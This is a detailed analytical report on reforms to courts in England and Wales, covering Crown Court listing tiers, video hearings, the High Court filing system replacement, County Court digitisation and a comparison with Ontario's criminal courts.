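- the likely effect of delay on people's safety, wellbeing or recovery
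- the likely effect on the evidence, such as fading memories.

Efficient use of courtrooms and the availability of a particular barrister are secondary. If considerations conflict, the judge should normally choose the option that causes the least harm through delay.

The judge applies this principle by putting each case into one of seven tiers, normally at the plea and trial preparation hearing, the first main hearing in the Crown Court.

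| Tier | Cases | Usual type of trial date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any death, or a victim, witness or defendant so vulnerable that delay would have an exceptional impact | Fixed |
| 2 | Delay would do material harm to people or evidence; also witnesses from abroad, disputed expert evidence and trials of more than five days | Fixed |
| 3 | Other cases that need civilian witnesses | Flexible |
| 4 | Mainly police or documentary evidence, or otherwise suitable for a shorter trial | Flexible |
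| 5, 6 and 7 | Cases for a High Court judge, terrorism cases and economic crime cases | Fixed |

Sackman said the framework would prioritise rape cases, according to the New Law Journal's *New national approach to listing set for October* (2026), but sexual offences, including rape, normally belong in Tier 2. They move up to Tier 1 only if someone involved is highly vulnerable, and they can go lower, for example when the evidence is mostly digital. Whether the defendant is in custody does not determine the tier, although courts must still try to hold the trial within the legal limit on how long a defendant can wait in prison.

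The line between Tiers 2 and 3 looks hard to draw. Tier 2 includes any case that depends on what civilian witnesses remember, which could describe most cases with civilian witnesses. Judges have to decide whether delay would make a material difference, and they may reasonably disagree. If many choose Tier 2 to be safe, it will contain too many cases for them to get priority.

Leveson had wanted a more mechanical system that gave each factor an objective weight. The judges did not adopt weights, and the Judiciary of England and Wales' *National Listing Framework (Guidance No. 2)* also rules out any target for how many cases should fall in each tier. Fixed weights would be more consistent and easy for software to apply, but a formula handles unusual cases badly. Under the judges' approach, some of Lammy's postcode lottery may survive within the new tiers. Publishing each court's spread of cases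 by tier would show how much of it remains.

The framework will also be slow to change the existing queue. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *National Listing Framework (Guidance No. 5)*, a case in a higher tier has no automatic right to displace another trial. Existing trial dates stand unless there is a proper reason to look at them again, and an older case gets its tier only when it next comes before a judge. This is fair to people who have planned around a date, but the ranking will mostly govern cases that arrived recently. Ranking adds no courtroom time, so every case that moves up makes others wait longer.

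### Fixed dates, flexible dates and the end of the "floater"

Each trial now gets either a Fixed Date or a Flexible Date. The court gives a Fixed Date when it is highly confident that a judge and a courtroom will be free that day. It gives a Flexible Date when it has only a reasonable expectation that the trial will fit into a short period. Some courts will name a day and allow the trial to slip by a day or two within the same week. Others will name a period of up to a week and call the case at any time during it. A judge can depart from the usual type of date for a tier, for instance to offer a much earlier trial.

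These terms replace various local ones. A "floater" was, roughly, a trial without its own courtroom, and a "backer" was one that waited behind another trial. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *National Listing Framework* acknowledges that the words had come to mean different things in different courts. Some courts also used "warned lists", which gave notice that a trial might start at any time in a two-week period. The Court of Appeal criticised warned lists in November 2025, in a case where almost six years had passed between the incident and the first effective trial listing, according to Casemine's *R v PBN & Ors*.

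A one-week window is better than a two-week one, but it is still awkward for self-employed barristers, who can't safely accept other work for that week. The court should name the day at least two weeks ahead if it can. After that, a barrister's absence will not normally justify moving the trial if the client can find a suitable replacement without unfairness. Judges have good reason to be strict about this when a witness has waited two years, but the defendant may still lose the barrister who knows the case, and replacements are scarce.

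The practice direction also lets courts continue to overlist, which means booking more than one trial for the same slot. They must weigh the chance that some trials will collapse and the effect on people whose trial they cannot reach. Staff can no longer just give an unreached trial a new date. A judge must reconsider its priority at a hearing, and a trial that had a Flexible Date should normally get a Fixed one.

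Overlisting caused about a quarter of the 7,500 ineffective trials in 2025, so this could mean up to 2,000 hearings a year. At 15 minutes each, they would take about 100 sitting days, a small amount of court time that would be well used if the hearings stop the same victim from being turned away twice.

### One trial through the new timetable

Suppose a man pleads not guilty in November 2026 to causing actual bodily harm outside a pub. Two passers-by saw the fight. The judge decides that delay will not affect them unusually badly, puts the case in Tier 3 and gives it a Flexible Date in the week beginning Monday 8 November 2027.

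On 11 October 2027, four weeks before the trial week, the court publishes its Advance List of the trials due that week. During the week of 18 October, court staff hold a Case Progression Meeting with the CPS and the Witness Care Unit, which keeps witnesses informed. They go through each side's certificate of readiness and anything else the defence has sent in. They learn that one of the passers-by has booked a holiday for the trial week. With three weeks left, the prosecution can ask the witness to change her plans, apply for her to testify by video or ask a judge for a new date.

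The witness changes her plans, and on 25 October the court publishes the Firm List, which gives the trial a start date of Wednesday 10 November. The court publishes a draft of the Daily List by noon on the Tuesday before, and the final version by 3.30pm if possible. If the court has no room for the trial by Friday, the case goes back to a judge.

Under the old arrangements, the court might not have learned of the holiday until the morning of the trial, with a jury waiting. The timetable should reveal such problems earlier, along with missing evidence and unbooked interpreters. It is less suited to late guilty pleas. The defence need not attend the Case Progression Meeting, the defendant is not there, and nobody at the meeting can take a plea or decide a dispute.

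Leveson had recommended a national version of Liverpool Crown Court's Final Review Hearings, if a robust evaluation supported it. The judges responded by pointing to the new timetable. A staff meeting has the advantage of using no courtroom time, but a judge at a hearing can ask the defendant's lawyer directly whether the case is going to trial.

The larger doubt is whether lawyers and police will keep to the timetable. Courts already had rules for preparing trials, called Better Case Management. A judge-led group reviewed them and found the principles sound but compliance uneven, the Judiciary of England and Wales reported in July. The new practice direction requires much the same of the same overstretched people and appears to add no new penalty for ignoring it, though it does give the court a set week in which to find out who has fallen behind.

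### Local plans, transfers and blitz courts

Each of the 77 Crown Court centres must write its own Court Listing Plan, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *New Practice Direction on Listing will support criminal courts to prioritise cases*. The plan must set out how the court divides its time between tiers and other work, which kind of Flexible Date it uses, when it holds its weekly meeting and how lawyers can contact it. The Resident Judge, who leads the court, must submit a draft by about the end of March 2027. The Presiding Judges, who supervise the six regions, or "circuits", must approve it, and the court must publish it by about the end of June. In December 2026 the national rules apply everywhere, but a court can still lawfully have no published plan.

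Local plans partly address a concern within the profession. The Criminal Bar Association's *CBA Response to Consultation on Criminal Courts Listing* (2025) began by praising how listing officers and barristers' clerks already work together in many areas. A rigid national system could have damaged those relationships. The risk now is that, with 77 plans, old local habits will continue under new names.

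Blitz courts must also follow these rules. An assault on a police officer will often fall into Tier 4 because most of the witnesses are police. The cases in London's blitz would therefore wait behind almost all other cases under the ordinary ranking.

The closest match in the practice direction is a "Short Trial Court". A Resident Judge may set aside time for short cases that have a realistic prospect of ending without a full trial, and may hear them earlier than their tier suggests. Courts can therefore lawfully bring forward minor assault cases in the hope of guilty pleas. But the test applies to each case individually, so it would not obviously cover every charge in a category. A disputed charge of wounding with intent, which the London scheme also accepts, would need some other justification.

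Resident Judges can also run "Review Courts" for a limited period to check whether selected old cases are ready and still have the right priority. Both kinds of court must appear in the published plan. That should eventually make blitzes easier to track, including the drug-case blitzes that HMCTS says have taken place in Liverpool, Manchester, Sheffield and other cities.

A blitz that draws on several courts needs transfers, and these are now simpler. Listing staff can move a Tier 3 or Tier 4 case within a circuit on their own, unless it involves one of the gravest offences, such as murder or terrorism. Moving a trial for one of these offences still requires a Presiding Judge's consent. For a Tier 1 or 2 case, or a move to another circuit, the Resident Judges of both courts must agree. Leveson wanted moves between courts to become routine, and the written rules now allow this, though staff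 must still consider how far witnesses would have to travel and whether the barrister can follow the case.

### Case co-ordinators and the listing assistant

The new rules create a lot of work for court staff. If every centre meets weekly, there will be nearly 4,000 Case Progression Meetings a year, and someone has to chase the missing documents after each one. The obvious people to do this are the case co-ordinators Lammy promised to every Crown Court centre, who would also take over small decisions from judges.

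The listing rules allow staff to use powers that a judge has delegated, but the judge remains responsible. Each Resident Judge should make clear which decisions staff can take alone and which they must refer. This division matters because judges save no time if co-ordinators can decide very little, and the court does the work twice if lawyers routinely ask a judge to reconsider co-ordinators' decisions.

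The expansion does not seem to have reached every court by the time the rules took effect. The guidance for Resident Judges refers to "case coordinators or other case progression staff" and allows for differences between centres in how work is divided. In July the Judiciary of England and Wales was still discussing training for these officers "if implemented", a phrase from Leveson's recommendation. It supported in principle his proposal to route lawyers' emails to judges through the officers, but wanted to consult the professions first.

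The judges' response contains no results from the pilot, such as hours of judicial time saved or a change in the rate of ineffective trials. The ministry promoted the role again in October, so it presumably thinks the pilot went well. If it introduces co-ordinators a few courts at a time, it could measure their effect by comparing those courts with the ones that don't have them yet.

The AI listing assistant on trial at Preston and Isleworth is meant to help judges and listing officers decide when to hear cases. Little is public about how it works, and no results seem to be available. In July the judges said only that they were working with HMCTS to "explore" such uses of AI, on the principle that it must assist human decisions, not replace them. The new framework should make the tool more useful, because all courts will record tiers, types of date and time estimates in the same way. The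 Senior Presiding Judge can also order lawyers to supply listing information as structured data. The fairest measure of success would be whether fewer trials fail for lack of time at the two courts than at similar courts without the tool.

### Who can appear by video

On the same day as the listing rules, the Lady Chief Justice issued new guidance on video hearings. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Live Links in Criminal Courts* (2026) sets out who should normally attend by video, or "live link", at each type of hearing. Where video is the norm, nobody has to apply for it in advance, but the judge can always decide otherwise in the interests of justice.

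The result is more selective than the "remote first" principle Lammy had spoken of in February. In the Crown Court, defendants in custody can normally use video for bail applications, case management and most other preliminary hearings. They can also use it for sentencing, unless a victim is expected to attend. They should normally come to court for their trial and for the plea and trial preparation hearing. Defendants on bail should attend in person whenever the court requires them, and so should defendants who are under 18 or need an interpreter.

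The judges kept the plea hearing in person because they think face-to-face contact between defendants, lawyers and the court helps settle cases early. Courts can use video when attending in person is impractical, but only with proper facilities and private conversations before and after. The guidance warns that 15 minutes with a lawyer beforehand will rarely be enough if a guilty plea is realistic.

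The guidance can save only some prison journeys, because a prisoner who pleads not guilty will still normally travel for the plea hearing and for every day of the trial. The savings come from hearings between the plea and the trial, and from sentencing. HMCTS says fully remote sentencing courts already operate in Sheffield, Isleworth and parts of Wales. The judges are also helping to plan a pilot in which defendants would appear by video from police stations for their first hearings in the magistrates' courts, which would remove some of the journeys that Serco complained about.

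Leveson wanted police and professional witnesses to give evidence by video by default, but the judges were more cautious. Under the guidance, these witnesses should normally do so only if their evidence is limited or unlikely to face much challenge, and their credibility is not central. A forensic scientist with an undisputed report could appear by video, but a constable who says the defendant punched him would probably have to come to court. The change may therefore do little to help the Old Bailey blitz.

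Critics of video hearings worry most about the effect on defendants. Gibbs (2026), in *The dangers of the digital dock*, quotes a defendant who said of appearing by video, "It felt like what I said doesn't mean anything." One account doesn't show how common that feeling is, but the judges recognise the risk. Their guidance says that administrative convenience alone does not justify a video link, and a judge-led group is still trying to improve prisoners' access to their lawyers before remote hearings. If that access stays poor, courts may lose the time they save on prison vans when badly advised defendants change their minds.

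### Where the judges disagreed with Leveson

The formal response of the Judiciary of England and Wales, dated 17 July 2026, covers 33 of Leveson's 180 recommendations. The judges addressed only matters within the Lady Chief Justice's responsibilities and left policy to ministers and Parliament. In her foreword, Baroness Carr named many years of underinvestment as the most significant cause of the backlog. She welcomed the end of the cap on sitting days and said that removing it also allowed more flexible listing.

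The judges declined proposals for longer sitting hours, routine sentence indications, a pilot of later plea hearings, and a separate survey of judges about their careers. They said an existing survey already asks the relevant career questions.

Their reasoning on the plea-hearing pilot is the least convincing. They objected to the lack of reliable evidence, but the courts would have obtained that evidence by running the pilot. Their stronger arguments were that it could make waits even longer and that lawyers already have enough time if they follow the rules. They promised to reconsider if evidence emerges.

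Much of their support for the rest was conditional. They agreed to six recommendations, mostly about training, provided the Judicial College, which trains judges and magistrates, has enough money. They promised to consider a rule against raising new issues at trial without good cause, but also to weigh the risk to a fair trial. They saw practical difficulties in requiring every newly appointed advocate to review the case promptly and report any problems to the court. That duty would fall on barristers who often take over a case at short notice.

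## A new digital system for the High Court

Lammy promised more than £20 million for a new High Court computer system and more than £50 million to digitise the County Court, both over the spending review period, which ends in March 2029. These are mainly civil courts, so the money will not reduce the Crown Court backlog. The High Court has reason to act soon because its contract for the present system, CE-File, runs out by May 2028. As of early December 2026, no tender, supplier or launch date for a replacement seems to be public.

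### The High Court and its business cases

The High Court has three divisions. The King's Bench Division hears contract and negligence claims and challenges to public bodies, the Chancery Division hears disputes over companies, trusts and property, and the Family Division hears the most complex family cases. Lammy said the new system would serve the Business and Property Courts. Enyo Law's *Court modernisation announcement* (2026) says these consist of the Chancery Division, the Commercial Court, the Technology and Construction Court and the Financial List.

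These courts hear few cases, but some are very large. The Commercial Court normally takes claims worth at least £7 million, and two recent trials each lasted a year, according to the minutes of the Commercial Court User Group (2026). The Commercial Court, the Admiralty Court and the London Circuit Commercial Court together received 1,140 new claims in the year to September 2025, about 1 per cent of the Crown Court's annual intake. In December 2025 the wait was 16 weeks for a one-day application and 57 weeks for a trial of more than four weeks. These waits depend mostly on how many judges are free, so better software can shorten them only slightly.

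In June 2026 Lammy and Baroness Carr announced a new Business and Property Division to replace the Chancery Division. Solicitor News reported that the specialist courts will keep their identities and jurisdictions, so the change should not require very different software.

### CE-File and its faults

Lawyers use CE-File to start claims and file documents. According to the Legal Education Foundation, a charity, it was developed between 2013 and 2016 for the business courts in London's Rolls Building. HMCTS later extended it to the Court of Appeal's civil work, the Upper Tribunal, the Employment Appeal Tribunal and the regional business courts. Although the replacement is described as a High Court system, it will have to serve most of these too.

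Court staff check each document and accept or reject it. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 5C*, a rejected document does not appear on CE-File. In the Commercial Court, staff reject an urgent application if the claim form is missing, which can delay a freezing order. Users of the Administrative Court, which hears challenges to public bodies, complained that staff without legal training had rejected claims on legal grounds. The judge in charge apologised, according to the June minutes of the Admin Court User Group (2026).

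The limits on file size are also confusing. CE-File accepts up to 100 megabytes, email accepts up to 20, and a separate upload site has no limit. The court's guide still told people to split any bundle over 20 megabytes, a rule left over from an older system.

New software could spot a missing claim form before the lawyer submits the documents, and keep a record of rejected documents. It cannot stop staff from misunderstanding their powers, and HMCTS could correct the guide now, without waiting for the software. These complaints come from meetings of regular users, so they do not show how common each fault is.

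The new system will also need spare capacity. The Administrative Court received about 5,500 claims in a year, up from just under 4,000, and the judge in charge suspected that people without lawyers were using AI to write claims.

### Steps in replacing CE-File

The fullest public account of the project is HMCTS's *Strategic Engagement Group Meeting Chair’s Summary* (2025), from a December 2025 meeting with the legal profession. HMCTS wanted a modern system for staff, judges and outside users that would improve public search and disrupt working practices as little as possible.

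| Step | What HMCTS has to do | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Business case | Win approval for the aims, then the preferred option, then the contract | First stage approved; second in preparation |
| Specification | Ask users what they need and map how each court works | Under way since autumn 2025 |
| Build or buy | Choose between writing software and adapting a product | Undecided in December 2025 |
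| Procurement | Invite bids and sign a contract | No tender apparently public |
| Live cases | Move them across or finish them on CE-File | No public plan |
| Training | Prepare staff, judges and law firms | No public plan |
| Court rules | Ask the rule-makers to replace the rules written for CE-File | No public draft |

The timetable looks tight. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's contracts register, shows that Thomson Reuters supplies CE-File for between £9.6 million and £13.0 million. The contract ends in May 2027, but HMCTS can extend it by a year.

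HMCTS is also replacing the scheduling software it uses in about 300 courts. It wants the new product ready a year before it retires the old one, according to its notice on Find Tender. Stotles' *HM Courts & Tribunals Service Scheduling & Listing System* gives indicative dates of November 2025 for the tender and August 2027 for the start of service, a gap of 21 months. At that pace, even with no overlap between the old and new systems, HMCTS would have needed to invite bids for the CE-File replacement by about the end of August 2026 to have it running when the extended contract ends.

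HMCTS could go faster by using an existing framework agreement, as it did for the current contract, which was awarded a little over three months after bids closed. It could also take a newer product from the same supplier or negotiate a further extension. The lack of a public tender is therefore concerning, but it does not prove that the project has stalled.

Live cases are probably the hardest part. If old cases stay on CE-File until they finish, HMCTS will pay for two systems for well over a year, at roughly £3 million a year for CE-File alone. If it moves them to the new system, it has to transfer every order, deadline and confidentiality restriction correctly, because one lost document could matter a great deal.

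Since January 2026, parties in the Commercial Court and the Financial List have had to file documents used in public hearings in a new public section of CE-File, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Closing the open justice gap* explains. This pilot runs until the end of 2027. HMCTS will have to specify the new system before it knows whether the judges will make the pilot permanent, so it would be wise to include a public section anyway.

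The family courts offer a model for making a new system compulsory. Lawyers at five courts must now start certain children's cases online, but they can use other routes when the system is down or an application is urgent and out of hours, according to *MyHMCTS Portal* in Today's Family Lawyer. People without lawyers can still use paper. The High Court will need similar exceptions, since people seeking urgent injunctions at night cannot wait for the system to be repaired.

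### What £50 million may do for the County Court

The County Court handles over 1.7 million cases a year on a mixture of old and new systems. In March 2025 Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice, told MPs that only 23 per cent were digital from start to finish. Legal Futures' *MR* (2025) reported that he called this "very disappointing". HMCTS preferred a figure of 61 per cent of workload, which included housing possession work that it had not yet digitised. Vos said that number meant little, because it counted a three-day boundary trial the same as a two-minute online application.

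The new money should raise both figures. In May 2026 the chief executive of HMCTS, Nick Goodwin, told the Justice Committee that he aimed to make "core County Court work" digital from start to finish by March 2029, though a small part of the rollout would continue after that. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Nick Goodwin, Chief Executive of HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026) adds that this includes the most common ways of enforcing debts, while the rest of enforcement depends on future funding.

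Much of the rise in the percentages may come from bulk claims, which utility companies and debt collectors issue in large numbers. About 95 per cent of these go undefended, so judges rarely see them. Vos warned that the complex claims judges do see would stay on paper, and suggested putting them on the replacement for CE-File. If HMCTS adopts his suggestion, it needs to include these claims in the High Court specification now.

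Between December 2025 and April 2026, HMCTS replaced paper files in the civil courts with an electronic file-sharing system. Hilborne (2026) reports in *First pilots under Online Procedure Rules go live* that digital possession claims, for landlords and lenders seeking to recover a property, started at three county courts at the end of September. Vos had expected a first version in late spring. The housing ministry was funding that work when he spoke in 2025, so Lammy's £50 million may not have paid for it.

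### Three times quicker than what?

Lammy said that cases on the existing online services for money and damages claims moved "three times quicker through their early stages". This figure probably comes from Goodwin (2025), *Update on the HMCTS Reform Programme*, a letter to the Justice Committee. Goodwin wrote that judges and legal advisers made standard directions orders, which set the timetable for evidence and the hearing, three times faster after a claim was issued than they did for claims issued on older systems.

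The comparison covers the time up to one early order. The claims also differ in kind, because the online services only take claims with up to three parties, and more complicated ones stay on paper. Some of the difference would probably exist without new software.

Speeding up the early stages of a case does not guarantee that it will finish sooner. Suppose a directions order used to take 15 weeks and now takes five. A claimant whose case would have lasted 70 weeks saves at most ten, and nothing if the wait for a hearing grows by ten weeks. Goodwin said early analysis showed that digital cases also reached a final hearing much sooner, but he gave no figure. Legal Futures' *Don't be fooled by the civil court statistics* (2026) argues that people still wait more than a year for justice despite faster claims. Demand is also rising. *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (Rose, 2026)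 reports that the County Court received more claims in the second quarter of 2026 than in any quarter since the figures began in 2009.

The claim is a fair argument for digitising more of the County Court, where many cases are still on paper. It gives little support to the High Court project, because High Court lawyers already file electronically and replacing one digital system with another is unlikely to produce a similar gain.

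### The trade surplus

The government also argued that the civil courts support Britain's exports of legal services. Lammy put the trade surplus in legal services at £8.9 billion in his speech and £7.4 billion in his written statement to the UK Parliament the same day. Neither document gives a year or a source for its figure. The figures may come from different years, but it is unclear which is right.

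The choice makes little difference to the case for new software. The surplus is what foreign clients pay British lawyers minus what British clients pay foreign ones, and it includes advice on deals that never involve a court. To justify the spending, the ministry would need to show how much of this work depends on the High Court and how much would go elsewhere because of poor software. Clients probably care more about the judges, the law and the wait for a trial.

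Still, £20 million is less than 0.3 per cent of either figure, so the system would not have to attract much business to be worthwhile. The stronger argument for it is that the courts cannot work without a filing system and the current contract is ending.

### What went wrong last time

The last court IT programme began with a promise of one integrated system for all the courts. UKAuthority's *Government injects hundreds of millions in court IT update* reported a budget of up to £75 million a year for five years and expected savings of over £100 million a year by 2019–20. According to The Legal Education Foundation, the budget later passed £1 billion and the savings target rose to £250 million a year.

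The programme closed in March 2025, after nine years instead of the four planned in 2016. By then it was saving £63 million a year, and Goodwin expected at least £135 million once all the changes had taken effect. He said it had come in under budget and would more than repay its cost. These are HMCTS's own figures, not an independent audit.

HMCTS spent £317 million of the total on the criminal courts, mainly on Common Platform, which holds case information for the courts, police and prosecutors. The system had managed over 2.3 million cases by December 2024. In October 2025 HMCTS discovered that 74 restraining orders issued through it had wrongly included victims' addresses. These were a tiny share of 123,000 orders, but each may have revealed to a dangerous person where the victim lived. HMCTS's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) blames human error and says the agency has since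 added technical controls.

The official evaluation is less informative about Common Platform than about the civil services. Its findings concern civil, family and tribunal work unless it specifically mentions crime, according to the *HMCTS Reform Evaluation Thematic Report Summary*.

Other problems from these years suggest what to watch for in the High Court.

| What happened before | What to watch for with CE-File |
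|---|---|
| HMCTS planned to digitise ten smaller tribunals and completed one within the programme | Courts or tribunals quietly leaving the project |
| A supplier unexpectedly closed the platform for pre-recorded evidence | No agreed support for CE-File after May 2028 |
| Documents disappeared from view when several people updated a case at once | No test with large legal teams filing on the same evening |
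| A fault in the immigration tribunal's system may have led to 95 appeals being wrongly struck out for unpaid fees | Automatic rejections that no person checks |
| A missing link between two systems left about 6,000 completed cases in Cardiff out of the tribunal figures | Sudden jumps in the statistics after launch |

HMCTS says it has learned from the programme. According to its *Strategic Engagement Group Meeting Chair's Summary* (2026), it now prefers to test new systems in a few courts first and to involve judges and lawyers early. It has acted on this at least once, by pausing the national launch of a digital service for private family cases to fix technical problems. A similar delay in the High Court could be a good sign, provided CE-File is still running.

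HMCTS bought CE-File as a finished product and delivered its extension across the Royal Courts of Justice. The extension cost the programme £9 million, against £62 million for the online money and damages services, though the two jobs were very different and the £9 million may leave out later licence fees. This is also some reason to buy a finished product again, unless the user research finds needs that no existing product can meet.

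HMCTS is running nearly 30 major projects with a combined lifetime cost of about £2 billion, and the High Court system accounts for roughly 1 per cent of that. A project this small could easily lose staff and attention to criminal court reform or the new housing laws. By May 2027, HMCTS must either extend the CE-File contract or have a replacement ready.

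## Whether the Ontario Court of Justice is a sound model

Lammy began his February speech by describing a recent visit to the Ontario Court of Justice in Toronto. He called the court "digital by design" and "purposefully paperless", praised its quick judge-only trials for "summary and some more serious offences", and said that, above all, it works. The court does try serious cases without a jury, but defendants in Ontario can still choose a jury for most serious charges. The province's new digital court system does not yet cover criminal cases, and the court's backlog was growing well before the pandemic.

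Lammy's claims about technology and juries don't depend on each other. Ontario's lower criminal courts sat without juries long before they had computers, and a jury can try a case with all-electronic files.

### Who gets a jury in Ontario

Every criminal case in Ontario starts in the Ontario Court of Justice, and about 95 per cent finish there, according to the Ontario Ministry of the Attorney General's *2023-2024 Court Services Division Annual Report*. The court's judges always sit alone. The most serious cases mostly go to the Superior Court of Justice, which hears them with or without a jury.

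Canada's Criminal Code determines which court tries a case. Summary offences stay in the Ontario Court and normally carry a maximum of two years less a day in prison. For the more serious "indictable" offences, defendants can usually choose between a judge in the Ontario Court, a judge alone in the Superior Court, and a judge and jury there. They have no such choice for thefts of C$5,000 or less, which stay in the Ontario Court, or for murder, which must go to the Superior Court, normally with a jury.

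The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution, guarantees a jury for any offence with a maximum sentence of five years or more, except under military law. But many offences are "hybrid", so the prosecutor chooses whether to treat them as summary or indictable. For example, a man who injures someone in a fight outside a Toronto bar faces up to ten years and can have a jury if the prosecutor treats the assault as indictable. If it is treated as summary, he faces less than two years and a judge tries him without a jury. The prosecutor can therefore avoid a jury only by giving up the chance of a long sentence.

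| Ontario | Nearest equivalent in England and Wales | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario Court, summary case | Magistrates' court | Ontario uses a professional judge, England mostly volunteers |
| Ontario Court, robbery case | Crown Court with a jury | In Ontario the defendant has chosen a judge alone |
| Justices of the peace | Magistrates | In criminal cases, Ontario's mainly handle bail and early hearings |
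| Superior Court with a jury | Crown Court | Few Ontario cases get this far |
| Superior Court, judge alone | The judge-only division that ministers dropped in October | In Ontario the defendant normally chooses it |

The Ontario Court of Justice does the work of the magistrates' courts and some of the Crown Court's. In 2019 it completed 3,823 robbery cases and 2,456 sexual assault cases, according to its own figures. Lammy was right that it handles some serious crime, but in England most of its cases would be heard in a magistrates' court, which also sits without a jury.

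Lammy's plan would have let the court, not the defendant, decide whether to do without a jury. It covered offences such as theft and actual bodily harm, which have maximum sentences of seven and five years in England. Canada's Charter would probably have blocked such a plan unless Parliament lowered the maximum sentences first.

The remaining parts of the Courts and Tribunals Bill are closer to Canadian practice, since the 24-month limit they could give magistrates is almost the same as Canada's limit for summary offences. But a panel of volunteers could then try a defendant facing two years in prison, who in Ontario would have a professional judge.

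### How long cases take

The Ontario Court of Justice's backlog had been growing for six years when the pandemic began, according to the court's *Provincial Dashboard*.

| Year | Cases received | Cases completed | Pending on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 268,411 | 269,915 | 112,853 |
| 2013 | 229,140 | 231,681 | 89,500 |
| 2016 | 218,181 | 207,160 | 99,154 |
| 2019 | 240,736 | 220,548 | 120,999 |

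The Ontario court's pending cases rose by 35 per cent between 2013 and 2019. At the 2019 rate of completion, they would have taken about six and a half months to clear. The Crown Court's backlog at the time would have taken just under five months, even though its cases are more serious on average.

The pandemic made the queue much longer. The June 2021 edition of the Ontario Court of Justice's *Provincial Dashboard* gives 176,202 pending cases at the end of 2020 and 159,031 six months later. The ministry told the Ontario legislature's Standing Committee on Public Accounts (2023) that the number of pending cases in December 2022 was 21,000 below the peak. That suggests about 155,000, still more than a quarter above the 2019 level.

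Five months before Lammy's speech, the court's Chief Justice, Sharon Nicklas (2025), said in *Opening of the Courts* that it now handles about 250,000 criminal cases a year. She recalled telling the same audience a year earlier that the criminal justice system was "in a state of crisis", and said that "cultures of delay and inefficiencies continue to linger". That November, Ontario's government gave a more positive account to a committee of the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (2025), saying that a large expansion of the courts was already reducing the backlog. Both accounts could be true, but neither describes a court that simply "works".

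The average case took only 150 days in 2019, from the first scheduled court appearance to the last, but fewer than 4 per cent of cases ended after a trial. Prosecutors withdrew or judges stayed (halted) 47 per cent, and another 45 per cent ended in a guilty plea. The trial figure may be too high, because the court seems to count some preliminary hearings as trials. It recorded 138 homicide cases as completed after a trial, although murder trials belong in the Superior Court.

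Contested cases took much longer. Of those that went to trial, 64 per cent lasted more than ten months and 18 per cent more than 18 months, so the median was between 10 and 15 months. In late 2025, the median for Crown Court defendants who pleaded not guilty and went before a jury was 410 days, or about 13 and a half months. The English figure leaves out time in the magistrates' court, so the full wait is longer. Still, it is surprising that Ontario's trials without juries, before the pandemic, took anywhere near as long as English jury trials do now.

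The Ontario Court also wasted many trial dates. In 2019, 66 per cent of the cases that reached a trial date ended without a trial, because the defendant pleaded guilty or the prosecutor dropped the case. The closest comparable figure for the Crown Court in 2025 is about 41 per cent, excluding trials that had to be rescheduled. Judge-only trials don't prevent this, because a defendant can still plead guilty on the day.

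### The Jordan time limits

Canada penalises delay in a way that England does not. The Charter gives everyone charged with an offence the right to a trial within a reasonable time, and in *R v Jordan* (2016) the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that a case should take no more than 18 months in a provincial court, such as the Ontario Court, or 30 months in a superior court.

The time limit runs from when someone is charged. Judges subtract any delay caused by the defence or by exceptional circumstances. If the remaining time is over the limit, they presume that the delay was unreasonable. They must then stay the case, which ends it without a verdict, unless the prosecutor can show that the delay was reasonable.

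Suppose police charge a woman in January 2025 and her trial in the Ontario Court ends in October 2026, 21 months later. If her lawyer caused four months of the delay, it counts as 17 months and the case is not thrown out. If her lawyer caused only one month, it counts as 20 months and the prosecutor has to justify it.

Judges rarely stay cases for this reason in Ontario. They stayed 191 provincially prosecuted cases between July 2016 and August 2019, or about 60 a year, according to Ontario's Standing Committee on Public Accounts. The ministry told the committee that the rate was about 0.03 per cent of cases both before and during the pandemic, and that it had not lost a homicide case this way. In January 2026 the attorney general's press secretary put the rate at less than 0.1 per cent, according to CP24's *A matter of public safety* (2026).

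Arender (2025), in *Canada tosses out 10,000 criminal cases over trial delays*, repeats a much larger national figure from the Globe and Mail, that courts throw out or pause around 10,000 cases a year because of the limits. These included 525 sexual assault cases and eight homicides in 2023–24. The figure probably includes cases that went over the limit but ended for other reasons, such as weak evidence, because Ontario has well over a third of Canada's population and 0.1 per cent of the Ontario Court's cases would be only about 250 a year.

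The limits may have a larger effect on cases that never reach a stay, since prosecutors short of time have a reason to drop or settle some of them. Cases involving crimes against the person, which include assault and homicide, rose from about 57,000 in 2015 to 80,000 in 2025, while withdrawals before trial rose from 19,000 to 39,000. CP24 reported that the withdrawal rate rose from 33 to 48 per cent.

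That rate compares withdrawals with new cases, not completed ones, so it can rise when the court clears more old cases in a year, even if prosecutors are no more likely to drop each case. Measured the same way, the rate was already 38 per cent in 2019, so about a third of the increase came before the pandemic.

Lesley Pasquino of the Ontario Crown Attorneys' Association, which represents prosecutors, blamed a lack of resources and the growth of electronic evidence. She also criticised "stacking", a 2023 policy of booking four to six trials in one courtroom on the same day, which forces prosecutors to choose between them and withdraw some. English courts call a similar practice overlisting, though in England a trial that doesn't fit usually gets a new date. Pasquino's members would benefit from more funding, but she accepted that some withdrawals are right because the evidence is weak or a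 settlement is fair.

Canada's Chief Justice, Richard Wagner, still supports the limits. He said in 2026 that courts should never have to stay a case for delay and that society should find the means to hold trials in time, according to Law360 Canada's *Top judge backs Jordan juggernaut, warns bar against filing fake AI-generated precedents*. A similar limit would be dangerous in England now, because it could force courts to stay some of the Crown Court cases that have already waited more than two years. Victims in those cases would lose their chance of a trial because of a shortage of judges and lawyers.

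### The building and its computers

The Toronto courthouse opened in 2023 and combined six criminal courthouses. Correctional News' *Toronto Welcomes Spacious and Modern New Courthouse* (2023) describes a 17-storey tower of 775,000 square feet, the largest courthouse in Ontario. It has 63 courtrooms and ten rooms where lawyers can negotiate settlements. The project took five years and cost about £518 million, according to the Law Gazette.

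The Gazette's John Hyde, who visited the courthouse in autumn 2025, wrote that anyone from England and Wales would find it hard not to feel a little envious. He contrasted it with Cardiff's civil justice centre, where staff caught leaks from the roof in buckets. Toronto lawyers complained to him mainly that the colours were too bright and the lifts too slow.

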